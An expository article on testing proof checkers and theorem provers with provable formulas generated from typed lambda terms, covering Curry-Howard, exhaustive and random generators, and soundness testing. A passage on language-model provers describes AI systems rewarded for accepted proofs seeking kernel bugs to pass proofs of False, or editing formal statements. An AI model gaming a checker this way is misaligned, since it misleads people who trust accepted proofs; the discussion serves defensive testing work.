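# Testing proof checkers and AI provers with formulas generated from typed lambda terms

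## Proofs as programs, and the programs that check them

A proof checker is a program that reads a formula and a proposed proof of it, then accepts or rejects the proof. A theorem prover is given only the formula and has to find a proof. Mathematicians and engineers rely on both, and both contain bugs, so their developers test them. Test inputs can be generated from the simply typed lambda calculus, a very small programming language in which every program that has a type is also a proof of a formula. A computer can write millions of these programs and calculate the formula each one proves, so the tester knows a formula is provable before running any prover on it.

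Language models now also write formal proofs, and people trust these proofs because a checker has accepted them. An AI system whose training rewards accepted proofs may stumble on, or search for, an input that the checker wrongly accepts. Whether tests with generated formulas can justify trusting a checker used with such a system depends on facts about proofs and programs that are much older than AI.

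### Formulas, terms and three rules

The formulas belong to intuitionistic implicational logic. They are built from atoms, usually written A, B and C, which stand for arbitrary statements, and a single connective, the arrow, which means "implies". Arrows group to the right, so A → B → C is short for A → (B → C). A proof of A → B must give a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, also allows proof by contradiction and the rule that either a statement or its negation must be true, which intuitionistic logic lacks (Selinger 2008, *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*). The two logics differ even on formulas whose only connective is the arrow. Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, is true for every assignment of true and false to A and B, but it has no intuitionistic proof.

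The programs are lambda terms. A lambda term is a variable such as x, an application M N, which applies the function M to the argument N, or a function λx.M, which takes an argument x and returns M. For instance, λx.x returns its argument unchanged. Computing with a term means replacing (λx.M) N with M and substituting N for x in M. A term is in normal form when no part of it can be replaced this way.

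A function that takes an input of type A and returns an output of type B has the type A → B. The type of a term depends on the types of its variables, so the typing rules use a context, written Γ, which lists the variables and their types. The notation Γ ⊢ M : A means that M has type A in the context Γ. Three rules, one for each form of term, determine which terms have which types, and each corresponds to a rule of logic.

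| Shape of term | Typing rule | Logical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | If Γ contains x : A, then Γ ⊢ x : A | Assumption: if A is among the assumptions Γ, then A follows from Γ |
| Function | If Γ, x : A ⊢ M : B, then Γ ⊢ λx.M : A → B | Implication introduction: if B follows from Γ and A, then A → B follows from Γ alone |
| Application | If Γ ⊢ M : A → B and Γ ⊢ N : A, then Γ ⊢ M N : B | Implication elimination (modus ponens): if A → B and A follow from Γ, then B follows from Γ |

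Erasing the terms and the colons from the middle column gives the right-hand column. This match between types and formulas, and between terms and proofs, is the Curry-Howard correspondence. Haskell Curry noticed a version of it in 1934. The form used here goes back to Howard's *The formulae-as-types notion of construction* (1969), notes that circulated privately for years before he published them. Meleiro and Mariano's *Formalizing the Curry-Howard Correspondence* (2019) states it as a theorem with two directions. If a term has type A in some context, then A follows logically from the types in that context. Conversely, if A follows from some assumptions, then there is a term of type A whose variables have those assumptions as their types.

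Terms carry more information than formulas do. For example, the terms λx.λy.x and λx.λy.y are two different proofs of the formula A → (A → A), because one uses the first assumption and the other uses the second. Either term will do for testing a prover, which only has to settle whether a formula is provable, but a proof checker has to handle both.

### K and S

The K combinator is the function λx.λy.x, which takes an argument x, then an argument y, and returns x. (A combinator is a term in which every variable is bound by a λ.) To find its type, we give the variables unknown types, x : X and y : Y. The body of the inner function is x, which has type X by the variable rule. The function rule then gives λy.x the type Y → X, and applying the same rule again gives λx.λy.x the type X → (Y → X). None of these steps restricts X or Y, so they can be any types. Written with the usual letters, the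 type of K is A → (B → A).

Read as a formula, this means that if A holds, then B implies A. The term is its proof, read from left to right. "λx" means "assume A and call the assumption x", and "λy" means "assume B and call it y". The body, x, means that A holds by the first assumption. Discharging y yields B → A, and discharging x yields A → (B → A), which rests on no assumptions. The proof never uses y, which this logic allows. In *Linear lambda calculus and PTIME-completeness*, Mairson (2004) enters the definition of K into an interpreter for the programming language ML, which prints the same type without any help from the programmer.

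K has other types too. Substituting C → C for A, for example, gives (C → C) → (B → (C → C)), which is also a provable formula. Every type of K comes from A → (B → A) by such a substitution, so A → (B → A) is K's principal type. Every term that has a type has a principal type, and Selinger gives an algorithm that finds it.

The S combinator, λx.λy.λz.x z (y z), shows how the applications in a term constrain its type. Let z have type A. Since the term applies y to z, y must be a function from A to some type B, and y z has type B. The term also applies x to z, and then applies the result to y z, so x must take an A and return a function from B to some type C. The principal type of S is therefore (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)). Each application produces an equation between types, and solving these equations is called unification.

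Sometimes the equations have no solution. In λx.x x the variable x is both a function and its own argument, so its type X would have to equal X → Y, and no finite type contains itself as a proper part. So the term has no type and proves nothing. The soundness of the whole system depends on the occurs check, the test that catches such circular equations.

Schubert, Urzyczyn and Zdanowski (2024), in *Between Proof Construction and SAT-Solving*, state that every computation step preserves a typed term's type and that every sequence of steps ends. Every provable formula therefore has a proof in normal form, so a program that generates only normal forms misses no theorems except those that follow from its output by substitution. Tarau (2019), in *Formula Transformers and Combinatorial Test Generators for Propositional Intuitionistic Theorem Provers*, makes the stronger claim that a term and its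 normal form have the same principal type, which is not true in general. In one of Mairson's examples, a program with the principal type A → (A → A) evaluates to K, whose principal type is more general. Generating tests requires only the weaker fact that computation preserves the type.

### Why it is easier to make a theorem than to prove one

An algorithm can find the type of a given term without guessing which rule to use, because there is exactly one rule for each shape of term. It walks through the term, writes down equations and solves them. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the term's size. A principal type written out in full can be exponentially longer than its term, so implementations store repeated parts only once.

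The reverse problem, finding a term of a given type, is called inhabitation. By the correspondence, it is the same as proving the formula, and it requires a search. Schubert and colleagues describe the standard algorithm, which has two cases for implicational formulas. If the goal is an implication F → G, the algorithm adds F to the assumptions and makes G the new goal. If the goal is an atom, it chooses an assumption that ends in that atom and tries to prove everything to the left of the assumption's final arrow. If the assumption is just the atom, the branch is finished.

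For A → (B → A), the algorithm assumes A, assumes B, and must then prove A, which it has already assumed. For Peirce's law, it assumes (A → B) → A and must prove A. The only assumption ending in A is the one it has just added, and using it requires a proof of A → B. So it assumes A and must prove B, but no assumption ends in B. The algorithm had no alternative at any step, so the formula has no proof.

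Larger formulas offer more choices, because several assumptions may end in the same atom, each may bring several new goals, and every new goal may add assumptions that open further choices. The search uses only subformulas of the original formula, so a program that avoids loops will eventually finish, though it may take very long. Statman (1979), in *Intuitionistic propositional logic is polynomial-space complete*, proved that deciding whether a formula is provable in this logic is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including all those in NP. Švejdar (2003), in *On the Polynomial-Space Completeness of Intuitionistic Propositional Logic*, gives a simpler proof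 and confirms that the result holds even for formulas built only from implication.

The proof by Schubert and colleagues makes the source of the difficulty fairly clear. They turn a machine's states and memory cells into atoms and its instructions into assumptions, so that proving the formula amounts to reconstructing a run of the machine. The run may have exponentially many steps, so the search guesses the machine's state and memory halfway through, proves each half separately, and keeps splitting the halves. Any problem that a machine can solve in polynomial memory can be encoded in a formula made only of atoms and arrows.

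These are worst-case results. Many formulas are easy, and a decent prover quickly settles most small ones. Still, the testing method depends on the asymmetry. Starting from a formula means searching for a proof that may not exist, while starting from a term only requires calculating its type, which gives a formula that the term proves. Generating large numbers of useful terms is a separate problem.

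Inhabitation and type inference are both decidable for simple types. *Typability and Type Inference in Atomic Polymorphism* (2021) recalls that both are undecidable in System F, a richer calculus whose types can quantify over all types, so no algorithm settles every case of either problem. Proof assistants with rich type systems therefore keep type annotations in the finished proof, so the checker has the easier task of confirming types instead of inferring them.

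### Provers, checkers and kernels

For simple types, a proof checker takes only a few lines of code. Given a formula and a term, it infers the term's principal type and tests whether the formula is an instance of it. This requires no search and doesn't depend on how the term was found. A prover for the same logic has to search, and fast provers use many shortcuts that may contain mistakes.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) work on the same principle, but with a far stronger logic that can express almost all of mathematics. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) relied on Lean to settle 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. The project had more than fifty contributors, many of whom did not know one another, and used many automatically generated proofs. The paper describes Lean as having three parts. The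 first is a programming language in which people write definitions and proofs, often with the help of tactics, which are small programs that search for proof steps. Lean translates what they write into terms of a bare typed lambda calculus, and the second part, the kernel, checks those terms. The third is a compiler that turns Lean programs into C code.

Users are supposed to need to trust only the kernel. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) gives this design its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion, under which a small checker should guarantee the correctness of all the mathematics in the system. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has only several hundred lines. If a faulty tactic or other automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains when justifying trust in its own Lean proofs. However,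 most of the 27 further systems that the survey lists in an appendix had no such kernel.

Even in Lean, the kernel does not always check every part of an accepted proof, so acceptance can mean somewhat different things from one proof to the next. For flexibility and speed, Lean lets a user's program add statements to its store of established results without a kernel check. Bolan and colleagues guarded against this by replaying everything through the kernel from scratch and by running lean4lean, an independent Lean checker with its own code. Their project also banned tactics that hand large computations to compiled code, whose results the kernel does not check. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a formalised result in algebra, does use compiled code for 25 checking programs that run outside the kernel, so its readers have to trust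 Lean's compiler and interpreter too.

### Two ways to be wrong

A prover is sound if it succeeds only on provable formulas, and complete if it succeeds on all of them. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs, and complete if it accepts all of them. A failure of soundness is a false acceptance, and a failure of completeness is a false rejection. False acceptances do much more damage, because a false acceptance gives no sign of the error and later proofs may build on it. People notice false rejections, and either complain or rewrite the proof until it is accepted.

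A missing occurs check is a small but complete example. Without the check, a checker would accept the equation X = X → Y, and the term λx.x x would have the type X → Y. Because the checker treats X and X → Y as the same type, the term would also have the type X and could be applied to itself. The result, (λx.x x) (λx.x x), would have the type Y. Nothing constrains Y, so this term would pass as a proof of every formula. The mistake is easy to make. Prolog, the language of Tarau's generators, omits the occurs check from its ordinary unification for speed, so his code has to invoke it explicitly.

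In Lean or Rocq, the equivalent failure is a proof of False, a statement that by design has no proof and implies every other statement. Bolan and colleagues call kernel bugs that make this possible rare "but not entirely non-existent". They distinguish these bugs from a harmless case, in which someone derives False from two contradictory assumptions. The kernel is right to accept that derivation, since the fault lies in the assumptions. Listing the axioms behind a theorem reveals such assumptions but does not reveal a kernel bug.

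To detect either kind of error, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a source of the right answer for each input. For a known-good test, an input that the program must accept, the lambda calculus provides the oracle. K and A → (B → A) belong together because the formula was generated from the term's type. For a known-bad test, an input that the program must reject, the tester needs another oracle, such as a reference prover reliable enough to judge other provers by. Known-good tests would not expose the error in the checker without the occurs check, because that checker would accept every valid pair.

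### When a language model writes the proof

In this scheme a language model is another prover. It proposes a proof and the checker accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model or understand how it works. Recent papers make this argument explicitly. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which continues the study of algebraic laws, treats all its search programs as untrusted. They may miss a solution or emit a file that Lean rejects, but they "cannot make a false theorem pass kernel checking". The paper on the Morgan-Mullen conjecture, which reports the use of AI tools, similarly argues that it makes no difference to the proof's validity who or what produced the Lean code.

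That is right, but it assumes two things. The first is that the formal statement means what its readers think it means, which no kernel can check. Bolan and colleagues warn that some AI tools edit the statements and definitions along with the proofs, and that human review is the only protection. The second is that the kernel won't accept any invalid proof that the prover, human or AI, is able to find. Bolan and colleagues call the kernel one of the most "battle-hardened" parts of a proof assistant, and it probably is. But it earned that reputation mostly from people who were trying to prove true things, who would find a soundness bug only by accident and had no reason to want one. A system that is rewarded when the checker accepts earns the same reward for a proof of False as for a real proof, and for a hard theorem the proof of False may be much easier to find. The Equational Theories Project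 restricted the axioms that any contribution could use, as a precaution against "exploit"-based proofs of the kind an AI tool might submit. That blocks one route to a false proof, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the kernel itself has no other.

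## How provable formulas are generated

Tarau's test generators are short Prolog programs. Some list every proof or every formula up to a given size, and others pick large ones at random. Prolog suits the job because it tries alternatives in turn, backtracks when one fails, and has unification built in.

### Listing every small proof

The exhaustive generator lists lambda terms by size. Each λ counts as 1, each application as 2 and each variable as 0, so K has size 2 and S, with three λs and three applications, has size 9.

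The generator produces only normal forms, which are enough to prove every provable formula. This avoids much repetition. For instance, (λx.x) K and (λx.x) ((λx.x) K) both compute to K and prove the same formula. The restriction is also easy to program, because a normal form is either a function whose body is a normal form or a variable applied to zero or more normal forms. A function never stands on the left of an application, so the term can't be computed any further.

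The program starts with a size budget, an empty context and a completely unknown type. It then has two options at every point:

- It can spend one unit on a λ. The type must then have the form P → Q, with P and Q still unknown. The program adds a variable of type P to the context and goes on to build a body of type Q.
- It can take a variable from the context and apply it to some arguments, spending two units on each application. The program unifies the variable's type with the type that this position requires, and runs the occurs check each time.

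If unification fails, or the term does not match the budget exactly, Prolog goes back to the last choice and tries another. If the term is completed, unification has filled in only as much of the type as the term requires, so the result is the principal type. Inferring the type while building the term saves a lot of work, because the program drops a part such as x x as soon as it appears, instead of completing every larger term that contains it and rejecting them one by one. Tarau's last version follows the same steps but prints only the formula, without recording the term, which is enough for testing provers but not proof checkers.

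Size 4 is small enough to do by hand. There are ten normal forms of this size without free variables. The occurs check rejects three of them, λx.λy.x x, λx.λy.y y and λx.x (λy.x), because each would need a type that contains itself. The other seven prove these formulas:

| Proof | Formula |
|---|---|
| λw.λx.λy.λz.z | A → B → C → D → D |
| λw.λx.λy.λz.y | A → B → C → D → C |
| λw.λx.λy.λz.x | A → B → C → D → B |
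| λw.λx.λy.λz.w | A → B → C → D → A |
| λx.λy.y x | A → (A → B) → B |
| λx.λy.x y | (A → B) → A → B |
| λx.x (λy.y) | ((A → A) → B) → B |

For sizes 1 to 15, Tarau's program finds 1, 2, 3, 7, 17, 43, 129, 389, 1,245, 4,274, 14,991, 55,289, 210,743, 826,136 and 3,354,509 proofs, about 4.5 million in total. By the end of this range, each size has about four times as many proofs as the one before, so size 25 would have roughly a million times as many as size 15.

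These numbers count proofs, and different proofs can have the same formula. For example, λf.λx.f (f x) and λf.λx.f (f (f x)) both have the principal type (A → A) → A → A. Some theorems never appear. One is A → A → A, because its two normal-form proofs have the more general principal types A → B → A and A → B → B. Substituting A for B in either type produces the missing theorem, which is worth including because a prover could have a bug that shows up only when two atoms coincide.

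### Drawing large proofs at random

A prover that handles every small formula correctly may still run out of time or memory on a large one. Tests on large formulas have to use random samples, because there are too many formulas of that size to list.

The simplest way to sample typed terms is to generate random terms and discard those without a type. When Grygiel and Lescanne did this in *Counting and generating lambda terms* (2012), they had to generate about 50,000 terms of size 50 to get a typable one. Bendkowski's *How to generate random lambda terms?* (2020) gives an even lower typable share at that size, less than one in 100,000, and reports that the share tends to zero as terms grow. Growing the term from the typing rules avoids this waste, but Grygiel and Lescanne point out that such a program has to cut off endless branches at arbitrary places, so some terms come up more often than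 others of the same size.

Bendkowski, Grygiel and Tarau (2016), in *Random generation of closed simply-typed λ-terms*, get much further with a Boltzmann sampler, a general method for drawing random structures. It gives every term t of size |t| the probability

x^|t| / L(x),

where x is a number fixed in advance and L(x) is the sum of x^|t| over all terms. Terms of equal size are therefore equally likely, and a larger x gives larger terms on average. Each term is a variable, a function or an application. In this size measure a function adds 1 and an application adds 2, so

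L(x) = V(x) + x·L(x) + x²·L(x)²,

where V(x) is the part of the sum that comes from variables. Dividing both sides by L(x) leaves three fractions that add up to 1, and these are the probabilities with which the sampler picks each kind of term at each step. For an average size of 120, x is about 0.2956, and the sampler picks a variable 35.7% of the time, a function 29.6% and an application 34.7%.

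Without types, this method quickly produces terms of size 500,000. To get typed terms, the sampler infers the type as it builds the term and starts again at the first conflict. One run took 1,070,126 attempts and 4.4 seconds to find a typed term of size 137. Typed normal forms are harder to find. At size 20, one in 16 terms is closed and typable, but only one in 60 normal forms is. On an ordinary eight-thread machine, Bendkowski and colleagues generated typed terms up to about size 140 and typed normal forms up to about size 70.

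Tarau uses a sampler of this kind for normal forms, and a second method that needs no λs. Every closed lambda term can be rewritten using only S, K and application. The identity function, for example, is S K K. A proof then becomes a binary tree with an S or a K at each leaf. An algorithm by Jean-Luc Rémy draws such trees uniformly and in linear time. It starts with a single leaf. At each step, it picks a node at random, inserts a new branching point above it, and adds a new leaf on the left or right with equal probability. It repeats this until the tree reaches the desired size.

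Tarau's program labels the leaves at random and infers a type for the tree from the principal types of S and K. It discards trees that have no type or whose formula is smaller than a chosen minimum, since trivial formulas are very common. It can grow trees with two or three million nodes in a few seconds, but the trees it keeps are far smaller. In his example, the tree has size 60 and its formula must have size 40 or more. The trees needn't be in normal form, so they can yield theorems such as A → A → A that the exhaustive generator misses.

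### Why not just apply modus ponens?

The types of S and K are the traditional axioms of this logic, and each application in the tree is a modus ponens step. Repeatedly applying modus ponens to the two axioms and the theorems derived from them would also generate theorems, but Tarau considers the search for pairs that fit together computationally prohibitive. A collection of a thousand theorems has a million ordered pairs to try, and every success adds a theorem to compare with all the others. A random tree avoids this search because its shape determines in advance which results to combine, and type inference only checks whether they fit.

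Recent work suggests that he was too pessimistic about modus ponens, though right about blind search. In *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, Wernhard (2026) generates theorems from axioms by modus ponens. His program enumerates proofs in order of size or a similar measure, stores the most general formula each one proves, and builds larger proofs from the stored ones. To keep the collection manageable, it discards duplicates and, depending on the settings, formulas that are too large. The axioms are S, K and one for negation, which together give classical propositional logic. The benchmark was 1,374 theorems from Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics. A few runs of a few hours each produced proofs of 554 of them. Reusing frequently shared pieces of proofs as lemmas and adding further combinators brought the total to 734. Because the heuristics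 miss some theorems, the method cannot replace an exhaustive list, but it does find theorems that people thought worth recording.

### Listing every formula

These programs produce only known-good tests. For known-bad ones, Tarau has another exhaustive generator, which lists all implicational formulas with a given number of arrows, provable or not.

A formula with n arrows is a binary tree with n branching points and n + 1 leaves. The number of such trees is the Catalan number C(n), which is 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on. The program then places atoms at the leaves. Their names don't matter, only which leaves share an atom, so it divides the n + 1 leaves into groups in every possible way. The number of ways to do this is the Bell number B(n + 1). The total is C(n) × B(n + 1), which for two arrows is 2 × 5 = 10. In this table of the ten, each column has one of the two trees, and each row has one way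 of sharing atoms:

| Grouped to the right | Grouped to the left |
|---|---|
| A → A → A | (A → A) → A |
| A → B → A | (A → B) → A |
| A → A → B | (A → A) → B |
| A → B → B | (A → B) → B |
| A → B → C | (A → B) → C |

Only A → A → A, A → B → A and A → B → B are provable. This generator produces formulas without proofs, so a prover has to determine whether each one is provable. Tarau's counts for formulas with up to eight arrows give the following shares of provable formulas.

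| Arrows | All formulas | Provable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 75 | 24 | 32.0% |
| 4 | 728 | 201 | 27.6% |
| 5 | 8,526 | 2,201 | 25.8% |
| 6 | 115,764 | 27,406 | 23.7% |
| 7 | 1,776,060 | 391,379 | 22.0% |
| 8 | 30,240,210 | 6,215,192 | 20.6% |

Apart from a small rise at three arrows, the share of provable formulas falls steadily, and it keeps falling for larger formulas. Lescanne (2021), in *Almost all classical theorems are intuitionistic*, drew 20,000 random formulas from the same family, each with 100 leaves. Only 759 were provable even in classical logic, so at most 3.8% were provable intuitionistically.

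Many formulas in the full list differ only in the order of their assumptions. For example, A → B → C is provable exactly when B → A → C is. One version of Tarau's generator puts assumptions in a standard order and removes repeated ones, which cuts the number of tree shapes at size 9 from 4,862 to 1,223. This saves time, but it removes any test that would catch a prover whose answer depends on the order of the assumptions.

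### Too many easy formulas

Most large random formulas are very easy to classify as provable or unprovable. If a formula ends in the atom A and all its assumptions end in other atoms, it is not a theorem, because making A false and every other atom true makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false. In Lescanne's sample of 10,000 random formulas with 100 leaves, this test ruled out 9,315. Another 238 were theorems because the conclusion was itself one of the assumptions. Only the remaining 447 needed further analysis.

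Lescanne's larger sample of 20,000 formulas contained 759 classical theorems, and he used a few quick checks to show that 733 of them were intuitionistic theorems. His program looks for the conclusion among the assumptions, or for a pair of assumptions B and B → A when the conclusion is A. It also removes assumptions that are easy theorems and looks again. The remaining 26 were either harder intuitionistic theorems or purely classical ones like Peirce's law, and these are the formulas an intuitionistic prover is most likely to get wrong.

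The pattern also appears when the number of atoms is fixed. According to *How big is BCI fragment of BCK logic* (2011), a very large random formula over k atoms has its conclusion among its assumptions with probability (4k + 1)/(2k + 1)², which is 36% for two atoms and about 9% for ten. As the number of atoms grows, nearly all classical theorems are of this trivial kind.

Tarau found that random proofs, generated as typed lambda terms, also tend to prove formulas whose conclusion is among their assumptions, and he recommends filtering such formulas out of performance tests. Even at size 4, four of the seven formulas have this form. A test suite with a million random theorems may therefore contain few that require a prover to do more than match the conclusion to an assumption.

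### Short formulas with long proofs

Listing proofs by size has another weakness. It reaches every theorem that has a short proof, up to substitution, but a short theorem may have only long proofs. The formula A → B → C → D → E → A has five arrows and a proof of size 5. The formula

((((A → B) → A) → A) → B) → B

also has five arrows, but its shortest proof is λx.x (λy.y (λz.x (λw.z))), which has size 10 and uses the assumption x twice. Tarau acknowledges that his generator may miss small formulas with long proofs.

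The gap can become enormous, partly because a lambda term in normal form repeats a lemma in full at every use. Wernhard's example is the Metamath theorem peano3, whose proof has about 2.5 × 10²² steps when written out as a tree but only 3,647 when each repeated part appears once. Generators that share repeated parts can reach theorems like this one. But sharing cannot make every proof compact. In *A simplified lower bound for implicational logic* (2023), Jeřábek uses a fact about graph colouring to construct a sequence of implicational theorems whose proofs need exponentially many different lines.

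The generator that lists all formulas doesn't have this gap, because it doesn't use proofs. It lists the five-arrow formula above and the other 8,525 formulas of that length. But it only reaches small sizes, and it relies on a reference prover to determine whether each formula is provable.

### Making an easy formula hard

Since easy theorems are plentiful, Tarau also disguises them with a transformation that Grigori Mints published in 1992 in a study of the complexity of intuitionistic logic. The transformation introduces a new atom for each compound part of a formula and adds assumptions that make the atom equivalent to that part.

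For A → (B → A), let Q stand for B → A, and let P stand for the whole formula, which is now A → Q. The transformed formula is

(P → A → Q) → ((A → Q) → P) → (Q → B → A) → ((B → A) → Q) → P.

The first two assumptions make P equivalent to A → Q, and the next two make Q equivalent to B → A. If the original formula has a proof, these equivalences turn it into a proof of P. Conversely, if the new formula has a proof, it remains provable when P and Q are replaced by the formulas they stand for. Each of the four assumptions then becomes an implication from a formula to itself. These are all provable, so the conclusion, A → (B → A), is provable too. The transformation therefore preserves whether a formula is provable, so it can also turn easy unprovable formulas into harder tests that are known to be unprovable.

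It lengthens a formula only in proportion to its original size. Every arrow becomes six, so the example grows from two arrows to twelve. The new formula is harder to prove mainly because its conclusion, P, no longer appears among the assumptions, and a prover has to choose between assumptions, some of which lead nowhere. A careless search can even loop. For example, a prover can use the assumption Q → B → A to prove A by first proving Q, but it might try to prove Q by proving B → A, which leads back to A.

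Tarau's version also handles negation and "if and only if". He checked it by confirming that a trusted prover gave the same answer for small formulas before and after the transformation. Theorems transformed this way later exposed a bug in fCube, a strong intuitionistic prover that had passed his tests on small formulas.

### Beyond implication

Tarau's formula generator is easy to extend to all of intuitionistic propositional logic. The extended version allows "and", "or" and "if and only if" as well as arrows at the branching points of the tree, and adds negation. To limit the number of equivalent formulas, it sorts the parts of "and" and "or" and allows at most three negations in a row. It doesn't produce proofs, so a reference prover again has to determine which formulas are provable. Wernhard's method produces theorems containing negation together with their proofs, because his third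 axiom is about negation, but the logic is classical, so an intuitionistic prover may be right to reject some of them.

The method works best in linear logic, where a proof must use every assumption exactly once. Tarau and de Paiva (2020), in *Deriving Theorems in Implicational Linear Logic, Declaratively*, first generated all formulas and kept those for which an intuitionistic prover found a linear proof. This produced a few thousand theorems in 2,203 seconds. They then generated the proofs directly, as lambda terms in which each variable occurs exactly once. All such terms are typable, so the program never generates a term without a type and can skip the occurs check. In a few hours it produced 7,566,084,686 theorems with their proofs, using very little memory.

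Linear logic also removes the problem of short formulas with long proofs, at least for principal types. Tarau and de Paiva noticed that the total number of λs and applications in a linear normal form equals the number of arrows in its principal type. No two of these terms share a principal type, so each formula is generated only once. They describe the output as all the theorems of a given size, which is slightly too strong. Each atom in a generated formula occurs exactly twice, so the output omits instances such as (A → A) → (A → A), which is also a linear theorem. Tarau has since used the same kind of generated pairs, for both linear and intuitionistic logic, to train neural networks (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Logic and Practice of Programming (LPOP)*, 2020).

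Lean's logic is much further away. It uses dependent types, which can mention terms and so can state facts about particular numbers or functions. A generator for such a logic cannot simply leave the types blank and let unification fill them in, since type inference is undecidable even for the simpler System F. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (Norman and Avigad, 2025) presents a program, Canonical, that works in the opposite direction, taking a type and searching for a term that has it. Canonical proved 84% of the problems in the Natural Number Game, a set of introductory Lean exercises about arithmetic, in a total of 51 seconds.

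Each successful search pairs a statement with a proof, so a tool like Canonical could supply test inputs for a kernel. But Canonical is a complicated program that may have bugs, so if the kernel rejected a pair, the tester would have to find out whether the kernel or Canonical was wrong.

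## What a passed test suite proves

When a kernel rejects a generated proof, either the kernel or the generator has a bug. The tester learns much less when the kernel accepts one. A checker that accepted every input would pass all 4.5 million known-good tests from Tarau's exhaustive generator, but it would also accept K as a proof of False.

### What known-good tests miss

In a known-good test, the program either correctly accepts the input or falsely rejects it, so no number of these tests can reveal a false acceptance. The same is true of tests for provers, since a prover that answers "provable" to every formula succeeds on every theorem.

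To try out his tests, Tarau wrote a prover with almost exactly this defect. It implements the naive idea that a goal is provable if all its premises are. It accepted every theorem of the size he tested, and he needed a comparison with a trusted prover to catch its mistakes. The program is also less sound than his description suggests, because its last rule succeeds whenever the list of assumptions is empty. The list is empty at the start of every run, so the program accepts every formula that contains an arrow.

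Commercial software has had similar bugs. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports that Mathematica 4.2 returned 2 as the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, and infinity as the largest. Tests on solvable problems would not have shown that the program failed to detect contradictory constraints.

Tarau's definitions imply that random formulas known to be provable can reveal completeness bugs, although he writes in his introduction that they can reveal soundness bugs. He defines a soundness failure as a success on an unprovable formula, and he uses lambda terms only to look for provable formulas on which a prover fails. A reader who takes the introduction literally might call a checker sound after tests that could not have revealed a soundness bug.

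The introduction is right about some tools, though. A prover that runs out of time gives no answer, but a decision procedure always answers yes or no. If it reports that a known theorem is unprovable, that answer is false. The error is clearest when the tool also returns a countermodel, a small structure in which the formula is supposed to be false, because the tester can evaluate the formula there and find that it is true.

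Known-good formulas can also expose unsound reasoning if the prover returns its proofs. One of Tarau's provers returns a lambda term with every success, so a tester can infer the term's type and check whether it proves the formula. Some bugs also make a checker both accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones. For example, a checker that looks up the type of the wrong variable might accept K as a proof of A → (B → B). It would then also reject K as a proof of A → (B → A), and a known-good test would catch that error.

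### Proofs that a checker must reject

The lambda calculus makes it almost as easy to generate tests that a proof checker should reject as tests it should accept. A closed term proves a formula only if the formula is an instance of the term's principal type. Selinger's inference algorithm always stops, and it finds the principal type whenever the term has one. This gives an exact test oracle for whether a checker should accept any given term as a proof of any given formula.

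The checker must reject K as a proof of A → (B → B). K's principal type is X → (Y → X), and a substitution would have to replace X with both A and B to turn it into this formula. The formula is still a theorem, which λx.λy.y proves, so this kind of test can use a provable formula paired with a proof of a different one.

The seven typable normal forms of size 4 and their seven formulas make 49 pairs. Seven are correct, and a checker must reject the other 42. Most of these are easy to reject because the term and the formula have visibly different shapes. Near misses are better tests, and we can make one by changing a single occurrence of a repeated atom in a term's principal type to a different atom. The new formula is never an instance of the old one, because a substitution would have to replace the same atom with two different atoms. Every theorem has a repeated atom, since a formula whose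 final atom occurs nowhere else is false when that atom is false and all the others are true. Every known-good pair therefore yields at least one near miss with almost no extra work.

Terms without a type, which the generators discard in enormous numbers, are another source of known-bad tests, because a checker must reject them whatever the formula. The checker without the occurs check accepts (λx.x x) (λx.x x) as a proof of any formula, so a single test with this term exposes it. A suite of only normal forms would never expose this checker. When a checker compares a normal form with a formula, the formula determines the type of every variable, and each of these types is part of the formula. A type that contains itself cannot be part of a finite formula, so the missing check makes no difference for normal forms.

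A checker must be tested on more than normal forms, even though normal forms are enough to prove every theorem. The untypable random trees of S and K that Tarau's program discards would be more useful here, because they can still contain steps to compute.

Even an exact oracle has to run as a program, and the tester computes the expected answer the same way the checker does. If both use the same unification code, a bug in that code will produce the same wrong answer in both, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. Tarau recommends comparing results with a trusted type inference algorithm, but this only helps if someone wrote that algorithm separately.

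### Formulas that a prover must not prove

A prover is given a formula without a proof, so its known-bad tests must be unprovable formulas. The easiest way to find them is with a truth table. Every intuitionistic theorem is true in every row of its truth table, so a formula with even one false row is unprovable. For example, A → B is unprovable because it is false when A is true and B is false. More than 96% of the formulas in Lescanne's larger random sample have a false row.

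A two-valued truth table can't rule out formulas that are true in every row but have no intuitionistic proof. Of the 75 formulas with three arrows, 24 are intuitionistic theorems and 50 have a false row. The remaining one is Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A. Adding a third value, halfway between true and false, lets the table rule out Peirce's law too. But as Tarau notes, intuitionistic logic has no finite truth table, so any finite table that accepts all the theorems will also accept some unprovable formulas.

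A Kripke model, which consists of stages of growing knowledge, can settle these cases. Once an atom becomes true at a stage, it stays true at all later stages. An implication F → G is true at a stage if, at that stage and every later one, G is true whenever F is. Every intuitionistic theorem is true at every stage of every Kripke model, so a formula that is false at even one stage of one model has no intuitionistic proof.

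A model with two stages is enough to make Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, false. Let A be true only at the second stage, and let B be true at neither. Then A → B is false at both stages, because at the second stage A is true and B is not. So (A → B) → A is true at both stages, because its premise is false at both. But A is false at the first stage, so Peirce's law has a true premise and a false conclusion there and is false. A short program can check such a model by evaluating every part of the formula at every stage, so it doesn't matter how the tester found the model.

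The tester can instead run a decision procedure, such as a reference prover built on rules that logicians have proved sound and complete. It decides whether each formula is provable, but the tester has to trust its code.

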